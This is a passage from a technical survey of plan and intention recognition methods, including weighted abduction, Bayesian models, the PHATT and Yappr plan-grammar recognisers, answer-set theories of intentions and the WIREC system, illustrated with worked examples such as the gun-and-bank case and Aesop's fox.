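Another way to rank explanations is to give each assumption a numerical penalty and look for the set with the lowest total. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues described such a scheme, weighted abduction, in *Interpretation as Abduction* (1988). They developed it for TACITUS, a program that interpreted reports of machinery breakdowns. The program tried to prove each sentence from its knowledge base and assumed whatever it could not prove.

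The wording of a sentence affected the costs. "The compressor" normally refers to a compressor that the reader can already identify, so assuming a new one cost $10. "A compressor" usually introduces something new, so the cost was $1. These amounts were illustrative, and Hobbs and colleagues expected to find the real ones by experiment.

The costs also pass backwards through the rules. A rule has the form

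```
P1^w1 ∧ P2^w2 → Q
```

where w1 and w2 are weights, not powers. If it costs c to assume Q, it costs w1 × c to assume P1 and w2 × c to assume P2. When the weights add up to more than 1, it is cheaper to assume Q directly than to explain it, unless the program can already prove P1 or P2 or needs it for something else.

If two observations lead to the same assumption, the program merges the copies and counts the smaller cost. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, P1 and P2 imply Q1, while P2 and P3 imply Q2, and every weight is 0.6. If Q1 and Q2 cost $10 each, assuming both directly costs $20. P1, P2 and P3 cost $6 each, so assuming them instead costs $18, because P2 counts once.

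Plan recognition needs rules that lead from plans to actions. Horton and Hirst's *Knowledge About Planning* illustrates this with a doctorate. If the rule is that getting a PhD implies taking courses, passing a qualifying exam and writing a thesis, a recogniser that observes someone taking courses can abduce that the person is getting a PhD. If the rule is instead that these three steps together imply getting a PhD, neither simple deduction nor simple abduction can infer the PhD from the courses alone.

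In the gun-and-bank example, suppose it costs 10 to leave either action unexplained, and the rules are:

```
RobBank^1.2  → GetGun         Hunt^0.8       → GetGun
RobBank^1.2  → GoToBank       CashCheck^0.8  → GoToBank
```

The agent gets a gun and goes to a bank. The possible explanations then have these costs:

| Explanation | Weight of each rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither action explained | none | 10 + 10 = 20 |
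| One robbery | 1.2 | 12, paid once |
| A hunt and a cashed check | 0.8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| A hunt and a cashed check, with lower weights | 0.5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

At 0.8, the recogniser concludes that the agent is robbing the bank, and at 0.5 that the agent is hunting and cashing a check. It chooses the innocent explanation whenever that explanation's two weights add up to less than 1.2. The scheme has an advantage over counting plans. If the recogniser has seen only the gun, a robbery costs 12, which is more than leaving the gun unexplained, so it does not infer a robbery until it has also seen the trip to the bank.

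But the result depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Hobbs and colleagues thought the weights should in principle depend on probabilities in the texts of interest, but in practice they assigned them by "a rough, intuitive sense of semantic contribution" and adjusted them on sample texts. They were still working on an account of what the numbers mean. *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription* (Appelt and Pollack, 1992) sketched one in terms of logical models and argued that the method suits reasoning about an agent's mental state.

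Norvig and Wilensky, in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* (1990), doubt that a single number is enough to choose among explanations. Their example is a magician who pulls a rabbit out of a hat. Real magic would explain the rabbit completely, but it is very hard to believe. Sleight of hand is easy to believe but leaves out how the magician did it. That may satisfy a casual spectator, but not a rival who wants to copy the trick. Norvig and Wilensky conclude that a recogniser should measure how plausible an explanation is separately from how much it explains.

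They also object to always choosing the lowest-cost explanation, however small the difference. A driver at an intersection who hears a traffic officer say "don't, stop" could take it as an order to keep going or an order to stop. Noticing the ambiguity and looking for more information would be safer than acting on the interpretation with the slightly lower cost.

### Explanations over time

The event calculus can represent when things happen, which weighted abduction, as described so far, cannot. Shanahan described how to use the event calculus for abduction in *Prediction is Deduction but Explanation is Abduction* (1989).

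A recogniser can use the event calculus to infer an action it did not see, as in the radio example, and then look for plans that include both this action and the observed ones. The event calculus narrows down when the action happened but gives no reason to prefer one of these plans to another. Researchers added probabilities to it only later.

*E-RES*, by Kakas, Miller and Toni, describes a program that separates conclusions that follow from every explanation from those that follow from only some. Its language has predicates similar to those of the event calculus. In one example, vaccine A protects only people with blood type O, and vaccine B protects only people with other types. Fred, whose blood type is unknown, receives A at 2 o'clock and B at 3 o'clock. He is protected at 6 o'clock whatever his blood type, so the program can conclude this without finding out which vaccine worked. Similarly,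 a program that helps an agent could fetch something the agent needs under every possible plan. If the plans call for different help, the program still has to choose between them.

Paulo Quaresma and José Gabriel Lopes (1995) applied abduction and the event calculus to information-seeking dialogues. The observed actions are utterances, from which the program has to infer the speaker's plans and intentions. Horton and Hirst, who also based a representation of plans on the event calculus, show how such an inference can go wrong. Ann asks where Computer Science 104 meets. Bob tells her the room but adds that the class is full. He has correctly inferred that Ann wants to go to the classroom, but he wrongly assumes that she wants to take the course, when in fact she teaches it.

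Bauer and Paul (1993), in *Logic-based Plan Recognition for Intelligent Help Systems*, used a different temporal logic and then ranked the explanations. Their examples come from electronic mail, where a user may read a message and then store or delete it. The hypothesis that the user will read message 3 at some time does not entail that the user reads it now, so under the usual definition of abduction it would not explain the observation that the user is reading it now. Bauer and Paul therefore accept a hypothesis if the recogniser can make it specific enough to entail the observation while keeping it consistent with the recogniser's existing knowledge. This may also answer Kautz's objection that a plan to shop at a supermarket does not entail walking to a particular one.

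To rank the hypotheses, they use Dempster-Shafer theory, which can give weight to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among the members. In their example, the recogniser starts with a weight of 0.1 on "read and store" and 0.9 on the set containing both plans, because it knows little about the user. The user then reads a message. A rule in the library gives this observation a weight of 0.7 in favour of storing and 0.3 in favour of deleting. The theory multiplies the weights and gives each product to whatever the two hypotheses or sets have in common:

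```
store:          0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.70
delete:         0.9 × 0.3             = 0.27
contradiction:  0.1 × 0.3             = 0.03
```

The recogniser discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.97, which gives 0.72 for storing and 0.28 for deleting. If the user then asks for help, the recogniser can offer to store the message. The initial weights reflect the designer's knowledge of the user's habits, so the ranking is only as accurate as that knowledge.

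### Prior probabilities

According to Norvig and Wilensky, Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman began with a model much like weighted abduction but worried that its numbers had no theoretical basis. They replaced the costs with probabilities. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) use rules to build a Bayesian network from a knowledge base and then calculate which plans are most probable. A Bayesian network is a graph of propositions, such as "the agent is hunting" and "the agent got a gun", whose arrows show which propositions directly affect the probability of others.

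The calculation relies on Bayes' rule:

```
P(plans | actions)  is proportional to  P(plans) × P(actions | plans)
```

The first factor on the right is the prior probability, which is how likely the plans were before the recogniser observed anything. The second is how likely the actions would be if the agent had those plans.

Suppose that on a given day the probability that the agent goes hunting is 0.01, that the agent cashes a check 0.1, and that the agent robs a bank 0.000001. These numbers are only for illustration. Suppose also that hunting and cashing a check are independent, and that each plan is certain to produce its actions. Then the two explanations of the gun and the bank compare as follows:

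```
hunt and cashed check:  0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
robbery:                             0.000001
```

The two innocent plans together are 1,000 times as probable as the robbery, but Kautz's fewest-events rule favours the robbery. The rule would be right if all three plans had a prior probability of 0.01, since the robbery would then be 100 times as probable as the other two plans together. Goldman and colleagues argue more generally that probability theory supports a preference for fewer plans when the plans are equally likely, but can also take account of differences between them.

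Further observations can overcome a low prior. Suppose the agent puts on a mask at the bank, and that half of all robbers do this but only one in 100,000 customers who are also going hunting does. The mask is then 50,000 times as likely if the agent is robbing the bank, so robbery goes from one thousandth as probable as the innocent explanation to 50 times as probable.

Probabilities can also supply the costs for abduction. If the cost of a plan is the negative base-10 logarithm of its prior probability, hunting costs 2, cashing a check costs 1 and robbing a bank costs 6. The costs of independent plans add up because their probabilities multiply. The innocent explanation, hunting and cashing a check, therefore costs 3 and the robbery costs 6. The difference of 3 corresponds to the ratio of 1,000 to 1 between their prior probabilities.

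The designer still has to estimate the priors, and the assumption of independence may be wrong. If people often withdraw cash before a hunting trip, the joint probability of the two innocent plans is higher than the product of their priors. The right probabilities may also depend on whether the agent is a real person or a character in a story. If a story mentions that Jack bought a rope and later tied a mattress to his car, readers will assume that he used the rope he bought. Someone who saw both events in real life would have less reason to think so.

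*Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989) accounts for this difference with a single parameter in the network. Norvig and Wilensky describe it as the probability that two arbitrary things are the same, which should be higher in stories because authors tend to mention things that matter. They object that this cannot be right in general. If John and Mary each pick a whole number from one to ten, the chance that they pick the same number is 0.1, whether or not they are in a story.

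Norvig and Wilensky also doubt that people always rely on frequencies. They asked people about a text in which Jack wants to tie a mattress to his car, is also suicidal, and gets some rope. They guess that the probability of getting a rope is about 0.5 for someone with a mattress to tie down and about 0.001 for someone who is suicidal. The model would therefore rate the mattress explanation as far more probable, but most respondents found both interpretations and could not choose between them. This informal test concerned how people understand texts, so it does not show that a recogniser should ignore frequencies when working out what a real person is doing.

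### Modelling the agent's choices

Charniak and Goldman's networks, like Kautz's theory, do not use as evidence the fact that an action has not happened yet. If the space-station operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B, the goal may be power or oxygen. If the operator then does several other things without starting the oxygen generator, power becomes the better explanation. Goldman and colleagues argue that the earlier recognisers could not draw this conclusion because they could not represent that an action had not happened yet. They could only leave open whether it had happened or state that it never would.

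Goldman and colleagues instead start from a model of how an agent carries out plans:

1. At the outset, the agent adopts a set of goals, and for each goal chooses one of the methods in the plan library.
2. The actions that the agent can now perform form the pending set. They are the steps of the chosen methods that do not have to wait for another step.
3. The agent picks one action from the pending set and performs it.
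4. That action leaves the set, and any steps that were waiting only for it join the set. The agent then picks again.

To recognise a plan, the program finds every combination of goals, methods and choices that would produce the observed sequence, and calculates the probability of each. The model is therefore both abductive and probabilistic. The designer has to supply the probability of adopting each goal, choosing each method and picking each pending action. In their examples, Goldman and colleagues treat all methods for a goal as equally likely, and likewise all pending actions.

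This changes the odds in the gun-and-bank example. An agent robbing the bank has only one possible action at each point, first getting the gun and then going to the bank. An agent who plans to hunt and to cash a check could start with either the gun or the bank, and after getting the gun could go to the woods or to the bank. Under the innocent explanation, the observed order therefore has a probability of ½ × ½. With the same priors as before, this explanation has a probability of 0.00025, and its advantage over the robbery falls from 1,000 to 1 to 250 to 1.

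In the space-station example, the operator has three possible goals, more power, more oxygen and a higher temperature, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Goldman and colleagues calculated how the probabilities change as the program sees more actions:

| Latest action | Power | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Start generator B (after opening panel 1) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
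| Raise the thermostat setting | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because the operator may want both. Two operators who both want a higher temperature, one generating power and the other generating oxygen, show why the probabilities diverge. After the generator starts, the first operator has finished the power plan and can only check the temperature. The second could check the temperature or start the oxygen generator, so the check has a probability of ½, as does raising the thermostat setting. Each of these actions therefore halves the probability of the second explanation relative to the first. The probabilities in the table change more slowly because they include all the other combinations of goals and methods.

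The inference is sound only if the recogniser would have noticed the missing action had it happened. If no sensor covers the oxygen generator, not seeing it start is no evidence against the oxygen plan. The inference also depends on how the agent picks actions. An operator who always leaves the oxygen generator until last would mislead a program that treats all pending actions as equally likely. Goldman and colleagues suggest that the program could instead treat an action as more likely the longer it has been pending.

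The model also represents how context affects an operator's goals, which Kautz's theory could not. In one example, the operator wants more power if and only if there is a spacewalk to prepare for. Opening panel 2 is the first step in reducing power use. When the program is given the fact that there is a spacewalk, the probability that the operator will begin by opening panel 2 doubles from 0.146 to 0.292.

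The designer also does not have to decide which activities are End events. Operators of control systems often glance at a reading when they have nothing else to do, so the designer can give "check the temperature" some probability of being done for its own sake. If this probability is high, the program does not conclude from one check that the operator wants to raise the temperature. A single action can also serve two goals at once, which a parser does not allow.

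A recogniser that helps the agent has to distinguish the agent's actions from its own. Suppose plan p consists of steps a, b and c, plan q consists of a, d and e, and the two are equally likely. After the agent performs a, each plan has a probability of 0.67, because the agent may be following both. If the agent then performs b, p is certain, and the probability of q falls to 0.33, since p already explains a. If the program performs b on the agent's behalf, this provides no evidence about the agent's plan, so p stays at 0.67. But step c is now possible, and the probability that it comes next is 0.5. Goldman and colleagues calculate this using Judea Pearl's theory of interventions, in which an action from outside has effects but provides no evidence about the causes it would normally have.

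The model also assumes that an agent uses only one method for each goal. It does not represent the state of the world, so actions have no effects on it. Goldman and colleagues tested all their examples with a program, but they did not claim that it was efficient.

### Plan tree grammars

Geib and Goldman developed these ideas into a recogniser called PHATT, which they described in *A Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on Plan Tree Grammars* (2009). *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) explains how PHATT works and compares it with a faster version, Yappr.

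A rule in an ordinary grammar fixes the order of its symbols, but the steps in a plan grammar's rule can come in any order unless the designer adds a constraint. For example, making a pasta dish needs only one rule, with the constraint that the cook makes the noodles before boiling them. The cook can make the sauce at any time.

PHATT builds explanations from fragments of plan trees. Each fragment leads from a goal or subgoal down to an action that could come first, and leaves the other steps open. For each observed action, PHATT tries to attach a suitable fragment to an open step in a plan it is already tracking, or starts a new plan. If several ways work, it copies the explanation and extends each copy differently. It discards any explanation that cannot account for the new action. Since PHATT can track several plans at once, it can recognise that someone is looking after a child, doing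 the laundry and cleaning the kitchen at the same time.

The probability of an explanation together with the observations is a product:

```
P(explanation and observations) =
    the prior probability of each goal
  × the probability of each choice of method
  × 1 / (the number of possible next choices), for each observation
```

To find the probability of a goal, PHATT adds up the probabilities of all explanations that include it and divides by the total for all explanations, so it needs the complete set. *SLIM* (2017), a paper on a later recogniser, notes that PHATT builds all possible plans with each new observation. In the worst case, the number of explanations grows exponentially.

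Yappr has to consider the same explanations but stores less about each one, so copying them takes much less computation. Because new actions can only attach to open steps, it keeps a list of these steps and their order constraints and leaves out the tree above them. It also records which rules it used, which lets it rebuild the whole plan if somebody asks how the agent is pursuing the goal.

Geib and colleagues tested both programs on artificial plan libraries with 100 goals. Every plan had nine actions, in groups of three. The libraries differed only in how much order there was within each group. For each kind of library, the researchers generated 100 sequences of actions, each a complete plan for one goal. The average times in milliseconds were:

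| Order within each group | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order for all steps | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| One step must come first | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| One step must come last | 192.7 | 20.3 |
| No order | No answer | 15,728 |

With no order constraints, PHATT failed to finish even with several minutes to run. Yappr always finished, but took almost 16 seconds to explain nine actions. When one step must come last, both programs have to keep explanations with several copies of the same goal until the final action rules them out. Running time therefore depends heavily on the structure of the plans, even when their length stays the same.

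These tests measured speed but not accuracy. Every sequence was complete and free of errors, and every plan was in the library. Geib and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for plans missing from the library: let every action also count as a goal. The program can then explain any sequence, though an explanation with many separate goals will have a low probability. The program still cannot identify the purpose of the unknown plan.

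Like the model of Goldman and colleagues, PHATT and Yappr assume that the agent settles on all its goals before it starts to act. If the first sign of a goal appears late in the sequence, the program goes back and increases the number of choices available at each earlier point, because the agent is assumed to have had the goal already and could have begun the new plan then. The assumption excludes an agent who adopts a goal halfway through or abandons one, a case that Geib and Goldman treated separately.

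## Representing intentions in the recogniser, 2005 to 2012

PHATT and Yappr track the steps an agent has yet to take, but not whether the agent can currently take them. A cook who finds the stove in use will usually wait and boil the noodles later. A recogniser can predict this only if it has a rule that people normally keep their intentions. From 2005, several researchers added such rules to logical recognisers, along with rules about what agents can do and what they know.

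### Intended actions

Baral and Gelfond (2005), in *Reasoning about intended actions*, begin with a woman who tells her husband that she intends to leave work at 5. At 6, he assumes that she left at 5. He then finds an email in which she says that a meeting has held her up, and he later learns that it ended at 5:30. He now concludes that she left at 5:30. His reasoning relies on two defaults:

1. An agent normally carries out an intended action as soon as it is possible.
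2. An intention that the agent has not yet fulfilled normally persists.

The defaults also apply to sequences. An agent who intends to do several things in order intends the first now, and each of the others once the one before it is complete. Baral and Gelfond mention that when the wife of one of them missed a connecting flight, he correctly guessed that she would take the next one and met her at the airport when it landed.

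They wrote the theory in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for answer sets. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support, and a program can have one, several or none. In the rules, "not" is again negation as failure, while "¬P" means that P is definitely false. For single actions, the two defaults look roughly like this:

```
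occurs(A, T)       ← intended(A, T), not ¬occurs(A, T)

intended(A, T+1)   ← intended(A, T), not occurs(A, T)
```

The first rule makes an intended action occur unless the solver can show that it does not, for example because a precondition is false or the agent cannot do two things at once. If the action does not occur, the second rule carries the intention over to the next time point.

The main example in the paper has letters for actions, but it could describe someone who intends to drink two cups of coffee in a row. The record contains only this intention, which the person forms at time 0, the fact that the cup is full at the start, and a refill at time 2. The program works out the rest:

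| Time | Cup | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | The person drinks the first cup |
| 1 | Empty | The person intends to drink the second cup but cannot |
| 2 | Empty | Somebody refills the cup, and no other action can happen at the same time |
| 3 | Full | The person drinks the second cup |

Baral and Gelfond developed the theory for answering questions about journeys. In one of their examples, a plane on a round trip from Boston is due to leave Baghdad on day 5 and arrive home on day 6, but it breaks down in Baghdad for two days. The program infers that the plane reached Boston on day 8. In another, John is on a flight from Paris to Baghdad via Rome, and the police arrest him in Rome. The program infers that the plane is in Baghdad and John is in Rome.

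The second rule makes no exception for an agent who gives up. Baral and Gelfond acknowledge that someone who waits a long time may look for an alternative, but their program would keep predicting the original action.

### Filling in a partial history

These examples start with a known intention and predict actions, but a recogniser has to infer the intention. Gabaldon (2009), in *Activity Recognition with Intended Actions*, adapted the theory for an outside observer with an incomplete record. The record can include actions known to have happened or not to have happened, facts about the world at particular times, and any intentions the agent has declared. The program uses this record to infer what else the agent has done, what the agent intends and what may happen next.

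The designer supplies a list of activities, each with its steps in order, and marks some actions or activities as purposeful, meaning that a person might do them for their own sake. Taking a bus is normally not purposeful, since people take buses to get somewhere. Anything an agent does or intends that is not purposeful must be a step in some activity already in progress. This requirement resembles Kautz's component/use assumption, with purposeful activities in the role of End events. Gabaldon also requires that some activity justify the action from the moment the agent first intends it until it is complete, and that the agent have no unfulfilled intentions at the end of the period.

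Gabaldon's main example comes from the same kitchen as Kautz's. Three of the dishes matter here:

| Dish | Steps in order |
|---|---|
| Chicken marinara | Make marinara sauce, mix it with the chicken |
| Fettuccini marinara | Make fettuccini, make marinara sauce, mix them |
| Fettuccini alfredo | Make fettuccini, make alfredo sauce, mix them |

The record shows that the cook intends at time 1 to make fettuccini and is mixing chicken with marinara sauce at time 3. The cook does one thing at a time, and the program covers only four time points.

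1. Mixing the chicken with the sauce is not purposeful, so it must be part of making chicken marinara. The cook must therefore have made the sauce at time 1 or 2.
2. Making fettuccini is not purposeful either, so the cook is also preparing one of the fettuccini dishes.
3. Chicken marinara takes two actions and a fettuccini dish takes three. They fit into four time points only if they share an action, and the only one they can share is making marinara sauce. The second dish is therefore fettuccini marinara.
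4. In that dish, the fettuccini comes before the sauce. The cook must have made the fettuccini at time 1 and the sauce at time 2, and will mix the fettuccini with the sauce at time 4.

The program has used two facts to infer an unobserved action, two dishes and the next step. Vilain's parser could not have reached this conclusion, because it assigns each action to a single plan. Gabaldon also says that two earlier recognisers that used a logic of action needed an unbroken record from the start of the activity, and this example has no such record.

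But the conclusion depends on the limit of four time points. With five, there are four solutions. In one, the cook makes marinara sauce twice, and in others the second dish is fettuccini alfredo. A tight limit therefore favours explanations with fewer actions, much as Kautz's fourth assumption favours fewer End events. Gabaldon's program does not rank the solutions within the limit, and he suggests adding probabilities as future work.

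The program can also infer facts about the world from an intention. If the cook intended to boil the noodles at a certain time but the record shows that the cook did not, the program concludes that some precondition was not met, perhaps because there was no clean pan. This inference is only as reliable as the first default. If the cook could have boiled the noodles but put it off to answer the telephone, the program would wrongly conclude that boiling them was impossible.

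Gabaldon suggests that declared intentions could help detect attempted deception and errors, such as a patient forgetting to take a drug. But under his definitions, no solution exists if the patient intended to take the drug, was able to, and did not. A program could detect that something was wrong but could not explain what. He also lists recognising failed actions and abandoned activities as future work. He proves that the answer sets match his definitions when agents do one thing at a time. He expects the program to be slower than more specialised recognisers and reports no tests of speed or accuracy.

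### Restaurant stories and goals

The 2005 theory attaches intentions to actions and does not represent what the actions are for. Zhang, Benton and Inclezan (2018), in *An Application of ASP Theories of Intentions to Understanding Restaurant Scenarios*, show why this matters with a story. Nicole orders lentil soup at a restaurant. The waitress brings it and tells her that it is free, and Nicole eats it and leaves. Readers understand that she did not pay. But paying is one of the usual steps in eating at a restaurant, so under the 2005 theory Nicole intends to pay, the intention persists, and she pays as soon as she can.

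An earlier program by Erik Mueller made the same mistake. It combined event calculus rules about restaurants with a script, a fixed list of what customers and staff do. It found the last scripted action a story mentioned and assumed every earlier action in the script had happened too. It could therefore handle the free soup only if somebody had written a separate script without the payment. In Mueller's tests on 124 excerpts, it answered 70% of the questions correctly.

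Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini (2015), in *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents*, extended the 2005 theory by pairing each plan with a goal. An agent continues with a plan until the goal is true, the agent abandons the goal, or the plan can no longer succeed. If a goal is active but has no plan, the agent chooses one; otherwise it waits.

*An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used this extended theory from a reader's point of view. In Zhang and colleagues' refined version, asking for the bill and paying it form a small separate activity whose goal is to be done with payment. In the soup story, Nicole begins this activity at time 18, finds that the goal is already true, and stops at time 19 without doing anything. The program derives this result only because the designer gave payment a separate goal.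 If these were ordinary steps in a single plan for the whole meal, Nicole would still have to pay.

The program can also reason about plans that fail. If the restaurant has no lentil soup, the program infers that Nicole gives up her plan to eat some, but not what she does instead. If the waitress brings miso soup instead of lentil, the program finds four explanations: the waitress misheard the order, the cook misheard it, the cook heard correctly but made the wrong soup, or the waitress picked up the wrong dish.

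The extended theory has 111 rules, compared with 6 in the 2005 theory, and each sub-activity adds two time points, one for starting and one for stopping. It also allows an agent only one main goal at a time, so a waiter cannot serve two customers. Zhang and colleagues therefore used it only for the customer and kept the 2005 theory for the waiter and the cook. In their five test stories, using the extended theory for everyone took between 30% and 55% longer than this mixed version. The mixed version could handle the 27.5% of their 40 collected stories that had several customers, but not the 15% that required goals for the staff. For example, if a customer pays in cash as soon as the soup arrives and says she doesn't need a bill, the mixed version still has the waitress bring one.

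This task is easier than recognising an agent's goal, because a customer in these stories always wants to eat. Zhang and colleagues wrote 13 of the stories in their collection themselves, and they report running times but no overall accuracy. *What do you really want to do?* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2020) later adapted the extended theory for robots, where the program controls the agent. A robot that has to move two books to the library can stop early if it finds that someone has already moved the second one.

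### WIREC: event calculus graphs with weights

Gabaldon's program returns every solution that fits and cannot recognise an activity that is not on its list. Fariba Sadri's system, WIREC, ranks its hypotheses and can work without a stored plan. Sadri introduced it in *Intention Recognition with Event Calculus Graphs* (2010) and explained its weights in *Intention Recognition with Event Calculus Graphs and Weight of Evidence* (2011).

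In her example, a man called John is boiling water at home. He may intend to make tea or coffee, cook a meal or unblock a drain. His habits and his other actions are both evidence of which he intends. He usually drinks tea on cold days and never drinks coffee. If he takes out a jar of pasta sauce, a meal becomes more likely, and if he carries the water to the sink, it is probably for the drain.

WIREC keeps a description of the current state of the world, which it updates by the rules of the event calculus as it receives observed actions and sensor readings. A separate program has to turn the raw sensor data into actions. WIREC then looks for intentions in two stages:

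1. It consults the agent's profile, which records what the agent usually intends in particular circumstances and how they go about it. If the profile covers the current situation, WIREC takes the relevant plans from its plan library and tries to match the observed actions with them.
2. If the profile does not help, or if the actions do not fit any of those plans, WIREC turns to its basic action library. This describes the conditions and effects of individual actions, from which WIREC can put together partial plans of its own.

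An intention in WIREC can be either a fluent that the agent wants to bring about or an action that they want to be able to perform. Both libraries consist of graph fragments, small diagrams in which arrows lead from conditions to results. There are four kinds, which Sadri's rules for a radio can illustrate:

| Kind of fragment | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Someone presses the button, the radio has a battery, and it is off | The radio is on |
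| Termination | Someone presses the button, and the radio is on | The radio is off |
| Precondition | The person and the radio are in the same place | The person can press the button |
| Ramification | The person is in the kitchen, and so is the radio | They are in the same place |

A precondition determines whether an action is possible, while the conditions in an initiation fragment determine whether the action has its effect. For example, someone in the same room as a radio can press its button, but the radio will not come on without a battery. The plan library contains fragments already joined into complete plans, while the basic action library keeps them separate and WIREC joins them during the search.

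Because the fragments include conditions as well as steps, WIREC can detect when a missing step does not matter. Suppose a plan has two actions that serve only to make a third possible, and WIREC observes only the third. The agent may have found the conditions already in place and skipped the first two. A recogniser whose library lists only the steps might count those two actions as missing and rate the plan lower.

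### How the weights work

WIREC gives each possible result a weight of evidence between 0 and 1, which depends partly on how much the agent has done towards it. Sadri explains the weights with a small basic action library, in which a to e are actions and the other letters are fluents:

```
Effects                          Preconditions
a            → q                 p   → b̶e̶f̶o̶r̶e̶ a
```

Here action a brings about q, and p has to hold before a is possible. The remaining fragments are:

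```
a            → t                 q          → b is possible
c            → p1                q2 and q3  → r
b and p1     → q1                d and q4   → r1
b and p2     → q2                e and q1   → p3
```

WIREC observes a, and then c. It follows the arrows forward from each action and assigns these weights. The last column gives one way to read the letters as a story about John:

| Item | After a | After c | Possible reading |
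|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 1 | The water is hot |
| t | 1 | 1 | There is steam in the kitchen |
| b | 1 | 1 | John can pour the hot water |
| p1 | none | 1 | There is a teabag in the cup |
| q1 | 1/2 | 1 | John has tea |
| q2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | John has cooked pasta |
| r | 1/4 | 1/4 | John has a meal of pasta and sauce |
| p3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | The tea is in the living room |

After a, the fluents q and t are true, and q makes b possible, so all three have a weight of 1. The agent needs both b and p1 for q1. Action b is now possible, but the agent has done nothing towards p1, so q1 has a weight of 1/2. The same reasoning gives q2 a weight of 1/2. The agent needs both q2 and q3 for r. They have done nothing towards q3, and q2 has a weight of 1/2, so r has a weight of 1/4. The calculation for p3 is similar.

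Action c then brings about p1. Both conditions for q1 now have a weight of 1, so the weight of q1 rises to 1, and that of p3 rises to 1/2. Sadri does not state a general formula, but these numbers are all consistent with the weight of a result being the average of the weights of its conditions.

WIREC ignores the fragment that leads to r1 because neither a nor c contributes to it. It considers only actions that the agent's own behaviour has made fully or partly possible. Sadri contrasts this with GraphPlan, a planning program that considers every action possible in the current state.

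The weights are not probabilities. After c, five items have a weight of 1, but only three of them are already true, two because of a and one because of c. Of the other two, b is only a possible action, and q1 will become true only if the agent goes on to perform b. In the kitchen version, tea that John has not yet made has the same weight as steam that is already there. Evidence for one hypothesis also does not lower the weight of another. When John puts a teabag in the cup, the weight for pasta stays at 1/2, although the tea would also explain the hot water. How common each intention is affects the weights only through the profile.

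If the averaging formula is right, the starting values also depend on how finely the designer divides the conditions. Tea would start at 1/3 instead of 1/2 if the library also required a clean cup and John had done nothing towards getting one.

### Limiting the search

Following every arrow would soon produce too many hypotheses, so WIREC has several ways of cutting the search short.

The designer can mark some effects as mere consequences. Turning up a water heater increases the bill, but people do it to have hot water. WIREC uses consequences to update the state of the world and ignores them when inferring intentions. If the steam in John's kitchen were marked this way, WIREC would no longer treat it as a possible intention.

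Constraints exclude whatever the agent cannot or will not do. For example, John may be unable to climb ladders, or may never watch television when he has company. In the example above, if WIREC can infer that the agent cannot perform e, it drops the path to p3.

WIREC also has a cut-off threshold, and does not search beyond any item whose weight is below it. With a threshold of 0.3, it would not look past r or p3 after the first action. This saves time but makes distant intentions harder to find. In the example, the weight halves whenever a result depends on another condition that the agent has done nothing towards, so a long plan may stay below the threshold until the agent has carried out much of it.

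WIREC can also change the weights when it observes what the agent finds out. Sadri calls actions such as looking in a cupboard "knowledge-seeking". Suppose John looks in the cupboard, and electronic tags on the groceries show that it contains no tea. WIREC can infer that John now knows there is no tea, and it lowers the weight for making tea if he then boils water. If he had not looked, he might still be boiling water for tea that he wrongly believed he had. Kautz's theory could not make this distinction because it did not represent beliefs. Sadri does not specify how much the weight should change.

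WIREC assumes that it observes every action in the right order and that every action succeeds. The agent is assumed to be rational but can have several intentions at once. These assumptions are hard to meet when caring for elderly people at home, a use Sadri recommends for the system, because sensors miss some actions and some residents have trouble completing tasks. She lists incomplete observation and cognitively impaired agents among possible extensions.

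Sadri tested a prototype on cases that she generated automatically with an event calculus planner. The tests confirmed that constraints, thresholds and profiles reduce the search, but a threshold that stops the search early will almost always reduce it. How often the correct intention is kept matters more, and the 2011 paper gives no accuracy figures. The generated cases also came from the same kind of rules that WIREC relies on, so the tests could not measure how well it works for people whose behaviour does not follow the rules. Sadri acknowledges that WIREC needed larger tests and a realistic application.

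### A causal network and a planner

Gabaldon had suggested adding probabilities with P-log, a language that combines answer set programming with Bayesian networks. Luís Moniz Pereira and Han The Anh, at the same university, used P-log in a two-phase recogniser, described in *Intention Recognition via Causal Bayes Networks plus Plan Generation* (2009). The recogniser first ranks the possible intentions with a causal network, a Bayesian network whose arrows lead from causes to effects. A planner then works out how the agent could carry out the most likely ones.

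They illustrate the method with a fable by Aesop in which a fox praises a crow holding a piece of cheese, hoping the crow will sing and drop it. In their version, the crow is the recogniser and considers three intentions: the fox may want food, want the crow's territory, or simply want to please the crow.

The network has three layers. The top layer contains possible causes of the intentions, which are that the fox is hungry, with a probability of 1/2, and that the fox is friendly, with a probability of 1/100. The middle layer contains the intentions, and the bottom layer contains the observed action, praise. Each arrow has probabilities. For example, a hungry and unfriendly fox wants food with a probability of 0.9, and a fox that wants food but does not want to please the crow praises it with a probability of 0.6.

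The network can also change with the situation. Pereira and Han add a rule that if the crow's territory is a tree, an unfriendly fox wants it with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9. In the results below, the first column of numbers follows from the probabilities in the network, and Pereira and Han report the other two.

| Intention | Before the praise | After the praise | After the praise, if the territory is a tree |
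|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Territory | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Pleasing the crow | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As in the space-station example, the columns can add up to more than 1. The praise is strong evidence that the fox wants food, but it barely changes the probability of the territory intention, which was already high. A recogniser that reported only the second column would suggest that the praise supported both intentions.

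### Using plans to decide what to check

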